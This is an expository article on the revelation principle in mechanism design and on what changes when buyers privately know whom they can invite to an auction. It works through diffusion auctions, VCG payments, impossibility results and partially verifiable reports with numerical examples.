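# The revelation principle when agents privately know whom they can recruit

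## What does the revelation principle say, and what does its proof assume?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it. The designer, who chooses the rules, usually lacks facts that the participants know and may prefer to hide, such as what a painting is worth to a bidder or how much a household would be willing to pay towards a shared road. The revelation principle makes the search for rules manageable because any result that a set of rules can achieve can also be achieved by much simpler rules, under which everyone reports what they know once and nobody gains by lying.

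The usual proof of the revelation principle takes only a few lines. It gets harder when people also have private knowledge of whom they could recruit, because their reports then determine who else is there to report. Setting out the ordinary version in full helps show where problems might arise.

### The basic terms

Suppose there are $n$ agents. Agent i's *type*, written $t_i$, is everything the agent privately knows that matters to the result. In a simple auction, it is a single number, the object's value to that bidder. A *mechanism* gives each agent a set of possible messages or moves and has a rule $g$ that determines the outcome and payments for each combination of the agents' choices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, likens a mechanism to a machine that takes in messages and processes them.

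A *strategy* $s_i$ assigns a message to every type the agent might have. "Bid half of what the item is worth to me" is a strategy, while "bid 40" is only a message. To predict behaviour, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. In the more demanding kind, each agent uses a *dominant strategy*, one that is at least as good for that agent as any other, whatever the other agents do. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, each strategy only has to be best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and given the strategies they are using.

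The designer has in mind a rule $f$ that assigns an outcome $f(t)$ to every combination of types $t$, such as "the object goes to whoever values it most". The rule is *implementable* if some mechanism has an equilibrium that produces $f(t)$ for every $t$.

In a *direct mechanism*, an agent's only move is to report a type, truthfully or not. The mechanism is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, either in dominant strategies or in the weaker Bayesian sense.

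### The proof by simulation

The revelation principle is that if any mechanism implements $f$ in Bayesian equilibrium, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism does too. The principle also holds with dominant strategies in place of Bayesian equilibrium.

Suppose a mechanism with rule $g$ and equilibrium strategies $s_1, \dots, s_n$ implements $f$. Put a trustworthy mediator between the agents and the mechanism, with these instructions:

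1. Ask each agent, in private, for a type.
2. For each reported type $t'_i$, work out the message $s_i(t'_i)$ that this type would have sent in the equilibrium.
3. Feed those messages into $g$ and carry out the outcome.

From the agents' side this is a direct mechanism, with the rule $h(t') = g(s_1(t'_1), \dots, s_n(t'_n))$. If everyone is truthful it yields $g(s(t)) = f(t)$, as the designer wanted. It remains to check that truth pays. In the original mechanism, type $t_i$ did at least as well with its own equilibrium message as with any other message $m_i$:

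$$E[u_i(g(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i})), t_i)] \ \ge\ E[u_i(g(m_i, s_{-i}(t_{-i})), t_i)]$$

Here $u_i$ is the agent's payoff, the subscript $-i$ stands for all the other agents, and $E$ averages over their types using agent i's beliefs. The inequality holds for every $m_i$, so it holds for the message that some other type $t'_i$ would have sent. Substituting $m_i = s_i(t'_i)$ gives

$$E[u_i(h(t_i, t_{-i}), t_i)] \ \ge\ E[u_i(h(t'_i, t_{-i}), t_i)]$$

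which is exactly the condition that reporting $t_i$ beats reporting $t'_i$. For dominant strategies, drop the averages: the first inequality then holds against every combination of messages from the others, including any combination the mediator might send for them.

Myerson (2007) gives an informal version of the argument in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, he could also have gained in the original mechanism by lying to himself about his type before following his strategy, but no agent can gain this way in equilibrium.

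### Two bidders in a first-price auction

Two bidders submit sealed bids for an object, and the higher bidder wins and pays her bid. Each knows her own value for the object and believes the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder who bids her full value makes no profit even if she wins. In one equilibrium, described in *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021), each bids half her value.

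To check it, suppose the rival bids half its value. A bid of $b$ (up to 1/2) then wins whenever the rival's value is below $2b$, which has probability $2b$. A bidder with value $v$ therefore has an expected payoff of $2b(v - b)$, which is largest at $b = v/2$.

The mediator now asks each bidder for her value and submits half of it as her bid. The bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of what she reported. A bidder with value $v$ who reports $w$ wins with probability $w$, so her expected payoff is $w(v - w/2)$, which is largest at $w = v$. If her value is 0.8, she earns 0.32 on average by reporting it truthfully and 0.30 by reporting either 0.6 or 1. She has no reason to shade her report because the mediator already shades her bid.

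Truthful reporting is only a Bayesian equilibrium in this case. A bidder with value 0.8 who somehow knew that the rival had reported 0.2 would rather report 0.21 and pay about 0.1. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) give an example with dominant strategies, in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidding half one's value is dominant in that auction. Simulating it gives the ordinary second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest reported value and truthful reporting is dominant.

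### From many stages to one

The proof also works when the original mechanism has several stages. A strategy is then a plan that specifies the agent's next move for every type and for everything the agent may have seen so far. The mediator can still take one report from each agent, simulate the corresponding plans together from the first stage to the last, and announce the result. The new mechanism is static, meaning that each agent reports once, without first seeing anyone else's report.

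In a Dutch auction, the easiest case, the price starts high and falls until a bidder calls out and buys at that price. A bidder's plan is just the price at which she will call, so with two bidders and uniform values she again plans to call at half her value, and the mediator runs the same direct mechanism as before.

In the Japanese auction, the price rises in small steps, and at every step each bidder says whether she is still interested. Her natural plan is to stay in until the price passes her value. In the static version, the mediator collects reported values, runs the rounds internally, and sells to the highest reporter at roughly the second-highest value. A bidder in the live auction could act as if her value were 60, watch who drops out, and then switch to acting as if it were 90. She can't do this in the static version, because a report of 60 commits her to that type's whole plan.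 Every lie to the mediator corresponds to a departure from equilibrium in the live auction, though not every departure corresponds to a lie. Merging the stages therefore removes ways to deviate and adds none, provided one judges each plan as a whole, from the start.

It matters that the agents know their types at the start, because a single opening report cannot contain what they learn later in the game. In the direct mechanisms that Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) study in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, agents make a new report in each period. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) separates the claim that the mechanism can open with a truthful report from the claim that one round is then enough. When information is what is being sold, the second claim needs its own proof, and it fails if buyers can leave partway through and their signals are correlated with the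 seller's.

### Where it came from, and what it is for

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that only trivial mechanisms can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences. In the proof he used the simulation argument, which turns a mechanism with dominant strategies into a voting scheme. As Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard*, he picks a dominant strategy $\sigma_i(P_i)$ for each preference ordering $P_i$ a voter might have, and defines the scheme as $v(P) = g(\sigma(P))$.

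Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin proved both the dominant-strategy and the Bayesian versions of the principle in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (1979). Several others, including Myerson, independently reached the Bayesian version at about the same time. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Myerson's papers of 1979, 1982 and 1986 gave the principle its most general form, covering actions the designer cannot observe and mechanisms with several stages.

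The revelation principle is mainly used to prove impossibility results, because it removes the need to search through every conceivable auction, bargaining procedure or voting rule, which nobody could do. If each agent has K possible types, truth-telling in a direct mechanism requires K(K−1) inequalities per agent, one for each pair of a true type and a false report. If a rule $f$ violates any of them, no mechanism implements it.

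In Myerson's example, a seller owns an object worth either 0 or 80 dollars to him, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20. All four combinations are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. A plan to trade whenever it is worthwhile, at the price halfway between the two reported values, is not incentive compatible, because a seller with value 0 expects to gain 30 dollars by reporting honestly and 45 by claiming that his value is 80.

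Could a cleverer procedure do better? Call the seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100 eager, and the other two types reluctant. Let two eager traders always trade at 50. If just one trader is eager, let them trade with probability $q$, at a price that leaves the eager one a profit of $y$. Two conditions matter:

- An eager trader must not gain by posing as reluctant: $\tfrac12 qy + \tfrac12 \cdot 50 \ge \tfrac12 q(100 - y)$, which simplifies to $q \le 25/(50 - y)$.
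- A reluctant trader must be willing to take part, which requires $y \le 20$. Economists call a mechanism *individually rational* if no truthful participant ends up worse off than by staying out.

Trading in every worthwhile case means $q = 1$. The first condition then requires $y \ge 25$, which violates the second. The highest possible value is $q = 5/6$, with $y = 20$. Plans that treat buyer and seller differently do no better, because averaging such a plan with its mirror image gives a symmetric plan that satisfies the same conditions. So no haggling protocol, however many rounds of offers it has, will reliably complete every worthwhile trade between these two people.

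The plan with $q = 5/6$ also depends on private reports. A truthful static mechanism may not stay truthful when it is run in stages. If an eager seller first learned that the buyer had reported being eager, he could expect about 67 dollars from posing as reluctant, against 50 from reporting honestly.

### What the proof uses without saying so

To follow the second instruction and work out what each type would have sent, the mediator has to know the equilibrium, and a Bayesian equilibrium depends on what the agents believe about one another. Halving each report is right when values are uniform. But if high values are more common, so that a value falls below $v$ with probability $v^2$, bidders in the first-price auction would bid two thirds of their values. A mediator who still halved reports would then encourage exaggeration, since a bidder with value 0.6 would do best to report 0.8. Dasgupta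 and colleagues had already pointed out that the planner needs the agents' probabilities. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, shows that the designer must know the agents' shared beliefs exactly if the principle is to hold in every environment with at least two agents who each have at least two types.

The proof also reproduces just one equilibrium of the original mechanism, and the direct mechanism may have others that nobody wants. In Whitmeyer's simplest example, two agents each have a type of 0 or 1, and each wants to be truthful if the other is and to lie if the other lies. Lying together is then an equilibrium alongside honesty. A designer can remove it by offering a third message, with payoffs such that the third message always beats lying and truth beats the third message once lying is out of the picture. A direct mechanism has only as many reports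 as types and no room for the extra one. Replacing every mechanism with a direct one is therefore harmless, in general, only for a designer who counts on her favourite equilibrium. (Where she can use payments freely, and with private values and independent types, Whitmeyer finds direct mechanisms whose only equilibrium is truthful and which come as close as she likes to the original result.)

The proof also depends on the equilibrium concept. Simulation ensures that each agent's plan remains best as a whole, but some concepts require more. Sequential equilibrium also requires sensible behaviour and consistent beliefs after events that the equilibrium rules out. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that under this concept, direct communication can fail to achieve some outcomes that indirect communication achieves in multi-stage games where agents both hold private information and take hidden actions,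 but not in those where they only hold private information. The principle can also fail when agents judge each strategy by its worst case. In an older three-agent example, Dasgupta and colleagues give a rule that an indirect mechanism implements for such agents but no truthful direct mechanism can.

The designer must also keep her word. After the two bidders report 0.8 and 0.6, the seller knows that the winner would have paid almost 0.8, but the rules set a price of 0.4. If the bidders expect her to charge 0.79 instead, they will stop reporting truthfully. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, a pseudonymous introduction by badger (2014), lists this distrust among the reasons people often avoid direct mechanisms in practice, along with privacy and the complexity of a full type.

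Writing the payoff as $u_i(g(m), t_i)$ also assumes that messages matter to the agents only through the outcome, so sending one takes no effort or money. An employer might hire whoever passes an exam that able candidates can pass after a week's work and others only after a year's. The exam may separate the two groups, but a mediator who hires whoever *reports* being able can't, because anyone can make that claim without doing the work. Some acts can also be performed only by the agents, and Myerson's general version leaves these to them. The mediator sends each agent a confidential recommendation, and further inequalities ensure that following it is worthwhile.

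The substitution $m_i = s_i(t'_i)$ also assumes that type $t_i$ could have sent that message. Suppose an office pays ten dollars to anyone who shows a driving licence. Only licensed drivers can do so. If a mediator instead asks people whether they have a licence and pays those who say yes, everyone will say yes. The original inequality does not cover that lie, because unlicensed people had no way to show a licence. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) states a version of the principle in which each type has its own set of feasible reports, provided those sets respect what agents can and cannot verify.

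The mediator first asks each agent for a type, which presupposes a list of agents and a way to reach everyone on it. Dasgupta and colleagues, like most of the literature, begin with a finite set of agents numbered 1 to n, and no report changes n. An auctioneer who knows two collectors, each of whom knows others, has no such list. A third collector can report a type only if one of the first two tells them about the auction, and a collector who wants the painting has an obvious reason not to invite a competitor.

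## What changes when a type includes the people an agent can invite?

The auctioneer knows two collectors, Ann, who values the painting at 4, and Carl, who values it at 2. Ann also knows Ben, who values it at 10 and can only hear about the sale from her. In a second-price auction, Ann can keep quiet, win at a price of 2 and gain 2. If she tells Ben, he wins at a price of 4 and she gains nothing.

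Bidding her true value is still a dominant strategy for Ann, whoever else takes part, but she has no reason to invite Ben. To change that, a designer has to treat the fact that Ann knows Ben as part of her type and give her an incentive to invite him.

### The model

*Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) sets up the model that most later work uses. A seller has one item and can contact only the people in a set $r_s$. Each potential buyer $i$ has a type $t_i = (v_i, r_i)$, where $v_i$ is her value for the item and $r_i$ is the set of her contacts. A buyer who hears about the sale chooses a report $t'_i = (v'_i, r'_i)$, where $v'_i$ is her bid and $r'_i$ is the set of people she invites.

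Ann may bid anything, but $r'_i$ must be a subset of $r_i$. Takanashi, Kawasaki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Efficiency in Truthful Auctions via a Social Network* that a buyer can decline to pass the news to someone she knows, but can't pretend to pass it to someone she doesn't. So Ann's only decision besides her bid is whether to invite Ben.

The reports define a graph with an arrow from the seller to each person in $r_s$ and from each buyer to each person she invites. Someone takes part only if a chain of arrows leads to them from the seller. *Optimal Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhao, 2023) requires that everyone else get nothing and pay nothing, and that their reports make no difference to the others. The second condition lets the designer still write rules as functions of $n$ reports, as in the ordinary theory. The formula includes a report for Ben even if nobody invites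 him, but the result can't depend on it.

A buyer's payoff is her value for the item if she gets it, minus what she pays. A negative payment means she receives money. Contacts don't enter the payoff directly, so sending an invitation doesn't in itself lower a buyer's payoff, and Ann doesn't care how Ben fares. Researchers call mechanisms of this kind diffusion mechanisms, because news of the sale diffuses through the network. "Recruitment mechanism" means the same thing.

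### An invitation is both a message and an act

An ordinary report only gives the designer information, but an invitation also affects who else participates. If Ann bids 3 instead of 4, Ben can still bid, but if she doesn't invite him, the designer gets no bid from him or from anyone he would have invited. Zhao (2021), in *Mechanism Design Powered by Social Interactions*, models an invitation as a report of one's contacts and calls its effect on other people's participation a key challenge for the designer.

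The definition of incentive compatibility has to change too. In a recruitment mechanism, it means that bidding one's true value *and* inviting all one's contacts is a dominant strategy. Testing for dominance normally means holding the others' moves fixed, but Ann's choice affects whether Ben has a move at all. Li and colleagues therefore delete the reports of everyone whom a deviation cuts off and leave the remaining reports unchanged. This holds fixed what each person would do if invited.

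Similarly, individual rationality now requires that a buyer who bids her true value end up no worse off than if she had stayed out, whomever she invites. The designer therefore can't fine Ann for hiding Ben. If Ann really knew nobody, she would make the same report and have to pay the same fine.

The model is static, although in real time Ben can't bid until Ann has invited him. *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions* (Li, Hao and Zhao, 2020) describes how a seller might run such an auction. Each newcomer submits a bid and a list of invitations, and when submissions stop arriving, the seller reconstructs the network and works out who wins and who pays.

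### Paying Ann what Ben is worth

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG) is the standard way to get an efficient outcome, meaning that the item goes to the participant who values it most. It charges each participant the loss that her presence causes the others. With a single item, the extension to networks by Li and colleagues is

$$p_i = W_{-i} - (W - \pi_i v'_i)$$

Here $W$ is the highest bid, $\pi_i$ is 1 if $i$ wins and 0 otherwise, and $W_{-i}$ is the highest bid that would remain if $i$ stayed away. The network affects $W_{-i}$ because anyone the news can reach only through $i$ would be missing too.

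Suppose Ann invites Ben and everyone bids truthfully. Ben wins. Without Ann, only Carl would remain, so $W_{-i}$ for her is 2 and her payment is $2 - 10 = -8$, which means she receives 8. Without Ben, the highest bid would be 4, so he pays $4 - (10 - 10) = 4$. Carl's presence does not change who wins, so he pays nothing. The painting goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller gives it up and also makes a net payment of 4.

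A truthful bidder gains $W - W_{-i}$ under this rule. She can't affect $W_{-i}$, and inviting more people never lowers $W$, so inviting everyone is optimal. Ann gets 8 by inviting Ben and 2 by hiding him. But the rewards can add up to far more than the price. In an example from Li and colleagues, $l$ buyers stand in a line, the seller knows only the first, and the item is worth 1 to the last and nothing to the rest. The last buyer wins and pays nothing. Each of the other $l-1$ buyers receives 1, because the last buyer couldn't have been invited without them.

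### Letting Ann keep the painting

Li and colleagues then propose a rule that never loses money, the information diffusion mechanism:

1. Find the highest bidder, and list the people through whom every route from the seller to that bidder must pass, starting nearest the seller. Put the bidder at the end.
2. Go down the list. Give the item to the first person whose bid would be the highest if the next person on the list, and all who depend on that next person for their invitation, stayed away. If nobody earlier qualifies, the highest bidder gets it.
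3. The winner pays the highest bid that would remain without her and her own dependants.
4. Each person before the winner receives the difference between the highest bid without the next person's group and the highest bid without her own.

In the example, the list is Ann, then Ben. Without Ben, Ann's bid of 4 would be the highest, so she wins and pays Carl's bid of 2. Ben gets nothing. Ann gains 2 whether or not she invites Ben, which is enough for incentive compatibility but gives her little reason to invite him.

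Suppose Ann also knows Dora, who values the painting at 6. If Ann invites both Ben and Dora, Dora's 6 is the highest bid without Ben, so Ann no longer qualifies and Ben wins at a price of 6. Ann receives $6 - 2 = 4$, whereas hiding either recruit would leave her with the painting and a gain of 2. Zhao suggests thinking of this as resale, with Ann buying at 2 and selling at 6.

The seller collects 2 in both versions. In general, her revenue equals the highest bid that would remain without the first person on the list, so it is never negative and never below what a second-price auction among her own contacts would raise. The drawback is that the painting can go to someone other than the person who values it most. In the original example it stays with Ann, who values it at 4, although Ben values it at 10.

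*Emerging Methods of Auction Design in Social Networks* (Guo and Hao, 2021) shows a similar pattern in a larger sample network. In a second-price auction among the seller's contacts, the winner has a value of 3 and the seller earns 2. Under VCG, the winner has a value of 12, but the seller loses 2. Under the information diffusion mechanism, the winner has a value of 11 and the seller earns 4.

### Which recruitment auctions are truthful?

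Li, Hao and Zhao give conditions that cover every deterministic single-item auction of this kind. Take one buyer and hold fixed what the others would do. If she invites the set $r'_i$, let $\tilde{x}_i(r'_i)$ be what she pays if she wins, $\bar{x}_i(r'_i)$ what she pays if she loses, and $v^*_i(r'_i)$ the lowest bid with which she wins. The auction is incentive compatible exactly when four conditions hold for every buyer:

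1. Raising her bid never turns her from a winner into a loser.
2. Neither payment depends on her bid.
3. The difference between the payments equals her lowest winning bid: $\tilde{x}_i(r_i) - \bar{x}_i(r_i) = v^*_i(r_i)$.
4. Inviting more people never raises either payment.

It is also individually rational exactly when $\bar{x}_i(\emptyset) \le 0$, so that a loser who invites nobody pays nothing. The first three conditions are close relatives of what Myerson had proved for ordinary auctions in 1981. The fourth is new, and the second-price auction violates it:

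| Rule | Ben hidden: Ann pays if she wins | Ben hidden: if she loses | Ben invited: if she wins | Ben invited: if she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| VCG | 2 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| Information diffusion mechanism | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the second-price auction, inviting Ben raises Ann's price for winning from 2 to 10. VCG also raises her lowest winning bid to 10, but by paying her 8 if she loses. The information diffusion mechanism keeps her lowest winning bid at 2.

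To see why the conditions are sufficient, consider a buyer who wins when truthful but could lose on purpose while inviting only $r'_i$. By condition 3, her payoff from honesty is her value minus her lowest winning bid, minus $\bar{x}_i(r_i)$. Her value is at least her lowest winning bid, because she wins when she bids her value, so honesty earns her at least $-\bar{x}_i(r_i)$. Losing on purpose would earn her $-\bar{x}_i(r'_i)$, which is no higher by condition 4. A similar argument covers a loser who considers winning. A buyer who changes her report but not whether she wins can't gain either, because her bid doesn't affect her payment and inviting fewer people can't lower it.

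Bhattacharya, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Referral Auction Design*, extend the characterisation to auctions that award the item by lottery. Let $g_i(y, r'_i)$ be the buyer's chance of winning if she bids $y$ and invites $r'_i$, and let $p_i(0, r'_i)$ be her payment if she bids zero. Her chance of winning must not fall as she bids more, and the usual formula ties her payment to that chance. There is also a constraint on invitations, which must hold for every value $v_i$ and every subset $r'_i$ of her contacts:

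$$p_i(0, r'_i) - p_i(0, r_i) \ \ge\ \int_0^{v_i} \big(g_i(y, r'_i) - g_i(y, r_i)\big)\, dy$$

The left-hand side is the extra money she receives for inviting people, and the right-hand side is what she would gain from better odds by hiding them. In the worked example, a bidder who hides two recruits can gain at most 5/3 through better odds, and the auction pays her exactly 5/3 more for inviting them.

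The constraint on invitations is easy to break by accident. In 2018 Zhao and others generalised the information diffusion mechanism to several identical items and claimed to prove that it was truthful. Takanashi and colleagues found a four-item example in which a buyer loses if she passes on news of the sale, but wins at a profit if she doesn't. The original proof had asserted, without justification, that keeping quiet never helps. In *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) show that a second design has the same problem. In their three-item example, a bidder wins nothing if she invites her one recruit, but wins at a price of 6 if she doesn't. They trace the failure to the fourth condition and repair the design.

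### Why somebody has to give something up

No efficient, incentive compatible and individually rational rule can give Ben the painting without a loss to the seller. Efficiency fixes the lowest winning bids under any such rule. Ann must bid at least 2 to win if she hides Ben and at least 10 if she invites him, and Ben must bid at least 4.

- If Ann hides Ben and loses, she pays at most 0, so if she hides him and wins she pays at most 2 (condition 3).
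- If she invites Ben and wins, she still pays at most 2 (condition 4).
- If she invites Ben and loses, she pays 10 less than that (condition 3 again), so she must receive at least 8.
- Ben, who has no recruits, pays at most 4, and Carl pays at most 0.

The seller therefore loses at least 4, and the VCG payments are the best she can do. Li, Hao and Zhao prove this more generally, for any rule under which raising a bid or inviting fewer people never turns a winner into a loser. Among truthful and individually rational payments for such a rule, revenue is highest when the winner pays $v^*_i(\emptyset)$ and each loser pays $v^*_i(\emptyset) - v^*_i(r_i)$. For the efficient rule these are the VCG payments, which sometimes produce a deficit. So no recruitment auction is always efficient, incentive compatible, individually rational and free of deficits. Takanashi and colleagues had already proved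 this directly, by considering a bidder who is the only link to the person with the highest value.

These proofs concern dominant strategies. Zhao points to another route, which reduces the problem to a trade between two people. Without Carl, the seller knows only Ann, and Ann knows only Ben. If Ann hides Ben, she is the only bidder, and an efficient rule must give her the painting whatever she bids. The price can't exceed the lowest value she might have, say zero, or she would sometimes lose by taking part. Ann can therefore always get the painting for free, as if she already owned it, so transferring it to Ben amounts to a sale between an owner and a buyer with private values.

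Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, if the ranges of possible values overlap, no mechanism can complete every such sale that is worthwhile without an outside subsidy or forcing someone to take part. Myerson's example is a small case of this, since the seller and buyer could complete only five sixths of the trades in which just one of them was eager. The theorem also covers Bayesian equilibrium, so relaxing the demand for dominant strategies doesn't help by itself.

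The clash comes from recruiters who compete with their own recruits. Li, Hao and Zhao (2024) note in *Extended Abstract of Diffusion Auction Design with Transaction Costs* that it disappears if the recruiters are pure intermediaries. Suppose Ann is a dealer with no use for the painting. VCG would still pay her 8, but most of this is wasted, because it rewards her for bidding honestly when she doesn't bid. She gains nothing by hiding Ben, so the seller can sell to him at 2, Carl's bid, and pay Ann nothing or a small commission.

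### How much efficiency can the seller afford?

A designer might settle for guaranteeing only a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest value. To see the consequences for a deterministic rule, suppose that in the two-person line the painting is worth $v$ to Ann and $w$ to Ben.

If Ann comes alone, she must get the painting for free. If she invites Ben, then under the guarantee she cannot win with a bid below $\alpha w$, so by conditions 3 and 4 she must receive at least $\alpha w$ when she loses. Ben must win whenever $w$ exceeds $v/\alpha$, so he pays at most $v/\alpha$. The seller therefore makes a loss whenever $v < \alpha^2 w$. To guarantee even half of the highest value, the seller must accept a loss whenever Ann values the painting at less than a quarter of Ben's value.

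Takanashi and colleagues describe a family of auctions with this trade-off, one for each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Each guarantees the fraction $\alpha$, and its worst possible deficit is $\alpha$ times that of VCG.

Lotteries do better. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales values so that the highest possible one is 1. Its auction places participants in a line in a partly random order, but always puts recruits behind the people they depend on. Each person after the first wins with probability equal to the amount by which her bid exceeds the best bid ahead of her, and the first person gets the remaining probability. If someone other than the first person wins, she pays the first person the average of her own bid and the best bid ahead of her. The first person pays the seller a fee that doesn't depend on her own bid.

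Suppose 10 is the highest possible value in the running example, and the order follows distance from the seller. Ann and Carl are then equally likely to come first, and Ben comes last. Ben wins with probability 0.6, Ann with 0.3 and Carl with 0.1, so the winner's value averages 7.4, compared with 4 under the information diffusion mechanism. The seller earns 2.6 on average. Ann's expected payoff is 2.9 if she invites Ben and 2.0 if she doesn't, so she strictly prefers to invite him, unlike under the information diffusion mechanism.

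On the rescaled range, the winner's expected value is at least half the square of the highest value anyone places on the item. This guarantee weakens as that highest value falls.

Other designs give up some truthfulness. Guo and Hao describe a 2017 mechanism by Lee that is efficient and earns as much as the information diffusion mechanism, but bidders may misstate their values.

### How much can the seller earn?

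Bulow and Klemperer showed in 1996 that a seller earns more from a second-price auction with one extra bidder than from the best possible auction among the original bidders, so sellers have a good reason to want recruits. Zhang, Zheng and Zhao ask how much of this gain a recruitment auction can capture when the seller knows the distributions of bidders' values.

No truthful recruitment auction with $n$ participants earns more on average than Myerson's optimal auction would earn from the same $n$ people if the seller already knew them all. When everyone's value comes from the same well-behaved distribution, Myerson's auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, below which the seller refuses to sell.

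The seller can reach the bound if she correctly guesses how many bidders will arrive through the network. Suppose she guesses three. With fewer than three bidders she sells nothing, and with exactly three she runs Myerson's auction. If Ann then hides Ben, only two bidders remain and there is no sale, so she gains nothing by hiding him. With more than three, the seller sells only to a bidder who could have cut the number to exactly three by inviting fewer people and then won. The winner pays the lowest price she could have obtained that way.

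A seller who guesses wrong can lose everything. No auction is optimal for all networks, because such an auction would have to match Myerson's on every network, and in Myerson's auction Ann hides Ben from the seller.

Zhang and his colleagues therefore also look for a rule that earns reasonable revenue on every network. In one of their auctions, the item goes to the buyer closest to the seller among those who would win Myerson's auction if they invited nobody. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, this auction earns at least half the optimal revenue on every network. On a line of buyers, it is equivalent to offering the item to each in turn at a price of 1/2 until one accepts. The information diffusion mechanism earns nothing on a line, because removing the first buyer cuts off all the others and leaves nobody to set a price. Bhattacharya and colleagues find the revenue-maximising auction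 within a narrower class modelled on multi-level marketing, for bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### What depends on the revelation principle

These results all concern static direct mechanisms, in which each person submits one bid and one set of invitations. Some would hold even if the revelation principle failed here. For example, the information diffusion mechanism is truthful and never loses money, regardless of what other mechanisms can do. But a designer wants to read the impossibility result and the revenue bound as claims about every possible mechanism, and that reading is justified only if every mechanism has a truthful static equivalent.

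In their introduction, Li, Hao and Zhao cite Myerson's 1979 paper for the revelation principle. They add that, because each buyer can share the news only with a subset of her contacts, "the argument form that is used to prove the revelation principle also holds", but they don't write the argument out.

This matters because real sellers have many other options. The seller could take bids from Ann and Carl, announce that the price stands at 2, and then ask Ann what she would charge to introduce someone richer. Or the seller could sell to Ann at 2 and let Ann resell to Ben. The seller would then keep the 2, nobody would need a subsidy, and Ben would get the painting if he and Ann agreed on a price.

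If the reduction holds, a static mechanism can reproduce the whole sequence, including any haggling, so the impossibility result applies and some worthwhile sales will not happen. If it doesn't hold, the theorems don't settle whether a well-designed sequence of offers and introductions could get the painting to Ben every time.

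## Does the reduction hold when contacts can be hidden but not invented?

The revelation principle still holds when agents can hide contacts but not invent them, at least when agents have dominant strategies and invitations are free. Ann can leave Ben out of her report, for example, but she can't include him unless she knows him. The usual proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any type of agent could have sent any other type's message. Some restrictions on what people can claim break the principle, but this one doesn't, because someone who hides a few contacts and then a few more could have hidden them all at once.

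### A rule that works only if somebody lies

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied a designer facing one agent whose possible claims depend on his true type. The *reportable set* of a type contains the types that such an agent is able to claim, including the true one. In their three-type example, which Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, sets out in full, the designer chooses between two outcomes, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

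| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable set | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Payoff from $x_1$ | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Payoff from $x_2$ | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Outcome the designer wants | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |

Every type prefers $x_2$ by 5, and the designer wants to give it to types 2 and 3 only. She can do so by promising $x_2$ to anyone who reports 3 and $x_1$ to everyone else. Type 3 reports truthfully, type 2 lies by reporting 3, and both get $x_2$, as the designer intended. Type 1 can't report 3, so he gets $x_1$.

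The rule is therefore implementable, but not truthfully. In a truthful direct mechanism, a report of 2 must lead to $x_2$. Type 1 can report 2, so he would get $x_2$ as well.

The mediator from the usual proof doesn't help. Suppose type 1 tells the mediator that he is type 2. The mediator submits a 3, because type 2 would have claimed to be type 3, and type 1 gets $x_2$. Type 1 couldn't have submitted a 3 himself, so the equilibrium inequality doesn't cover this lie, as in the driving licence example.

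Strausz argues that the principle survives if one defines outcomes more broadly. The designer can ask for a claim that needs no proof and assign each claim an outcome and a verifiable report that the agent must make. An agent who claims to be type 2 gets $x_2$ only if he also makes the report "3", which type 1 can't make, so honest claims become optimal. In the recruitment auctions described so far, the seller can't attach such a condition, because a buyer reports her contacts by inviting them.

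### When two lies add up to a third

The reduction fails in the example because type 1 can claim to be type 2, and type 2 can claim to be type 3, but type 1 can't claim to be type 3. Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* rules this out by requiring that if type A can claim to be B, and B can claim to be C, then A can claim to be C.

To see why this is enough, write $M(A)$ for the reportable set of type A. The condition says that whenever $B$ is in $M(A)$, all of $M(B)$ is in $M(A)$ too. Suppose a mechanism with outcome rule $g$ implements $f$, and let $\varphi(A)$ be the report that type A makes in it, so that $g(\varphi(A)) = f(A)$. Now replace $g$ by $f$ and ask for the truth. If type A claims to be B, he gets $f(B) = g(\varphi(B))$. But $\varphi(B)$ is in $M(B)$ and so in $M(A)$, which means that type A could have made that report under $g$ and preferred $\varphi(A)$. Therefore

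$$u(f(A), A) \ \ge\ u(f(B), A)$$

and the lie doesn't pay. The argument also works with payments if $f$ and $g$ specify them as part of the outcome.

The converse also holds when there are no payments. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2008) state the theorem in *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize*. If the condition fails even once, some implementable rule has no truthful version. The three-type example shows how to find such a rule from any A, B and C for which the condition fails. Every type prefers $x_2$ to $x_1$, and the mechanism gives $x_2$ only for a report of C, so type B gets $x_2$ and type A gets $x_1$. A truthful version would have to give $x_2$ for a report of B, so A could get $x_2$ by claiming to be B.

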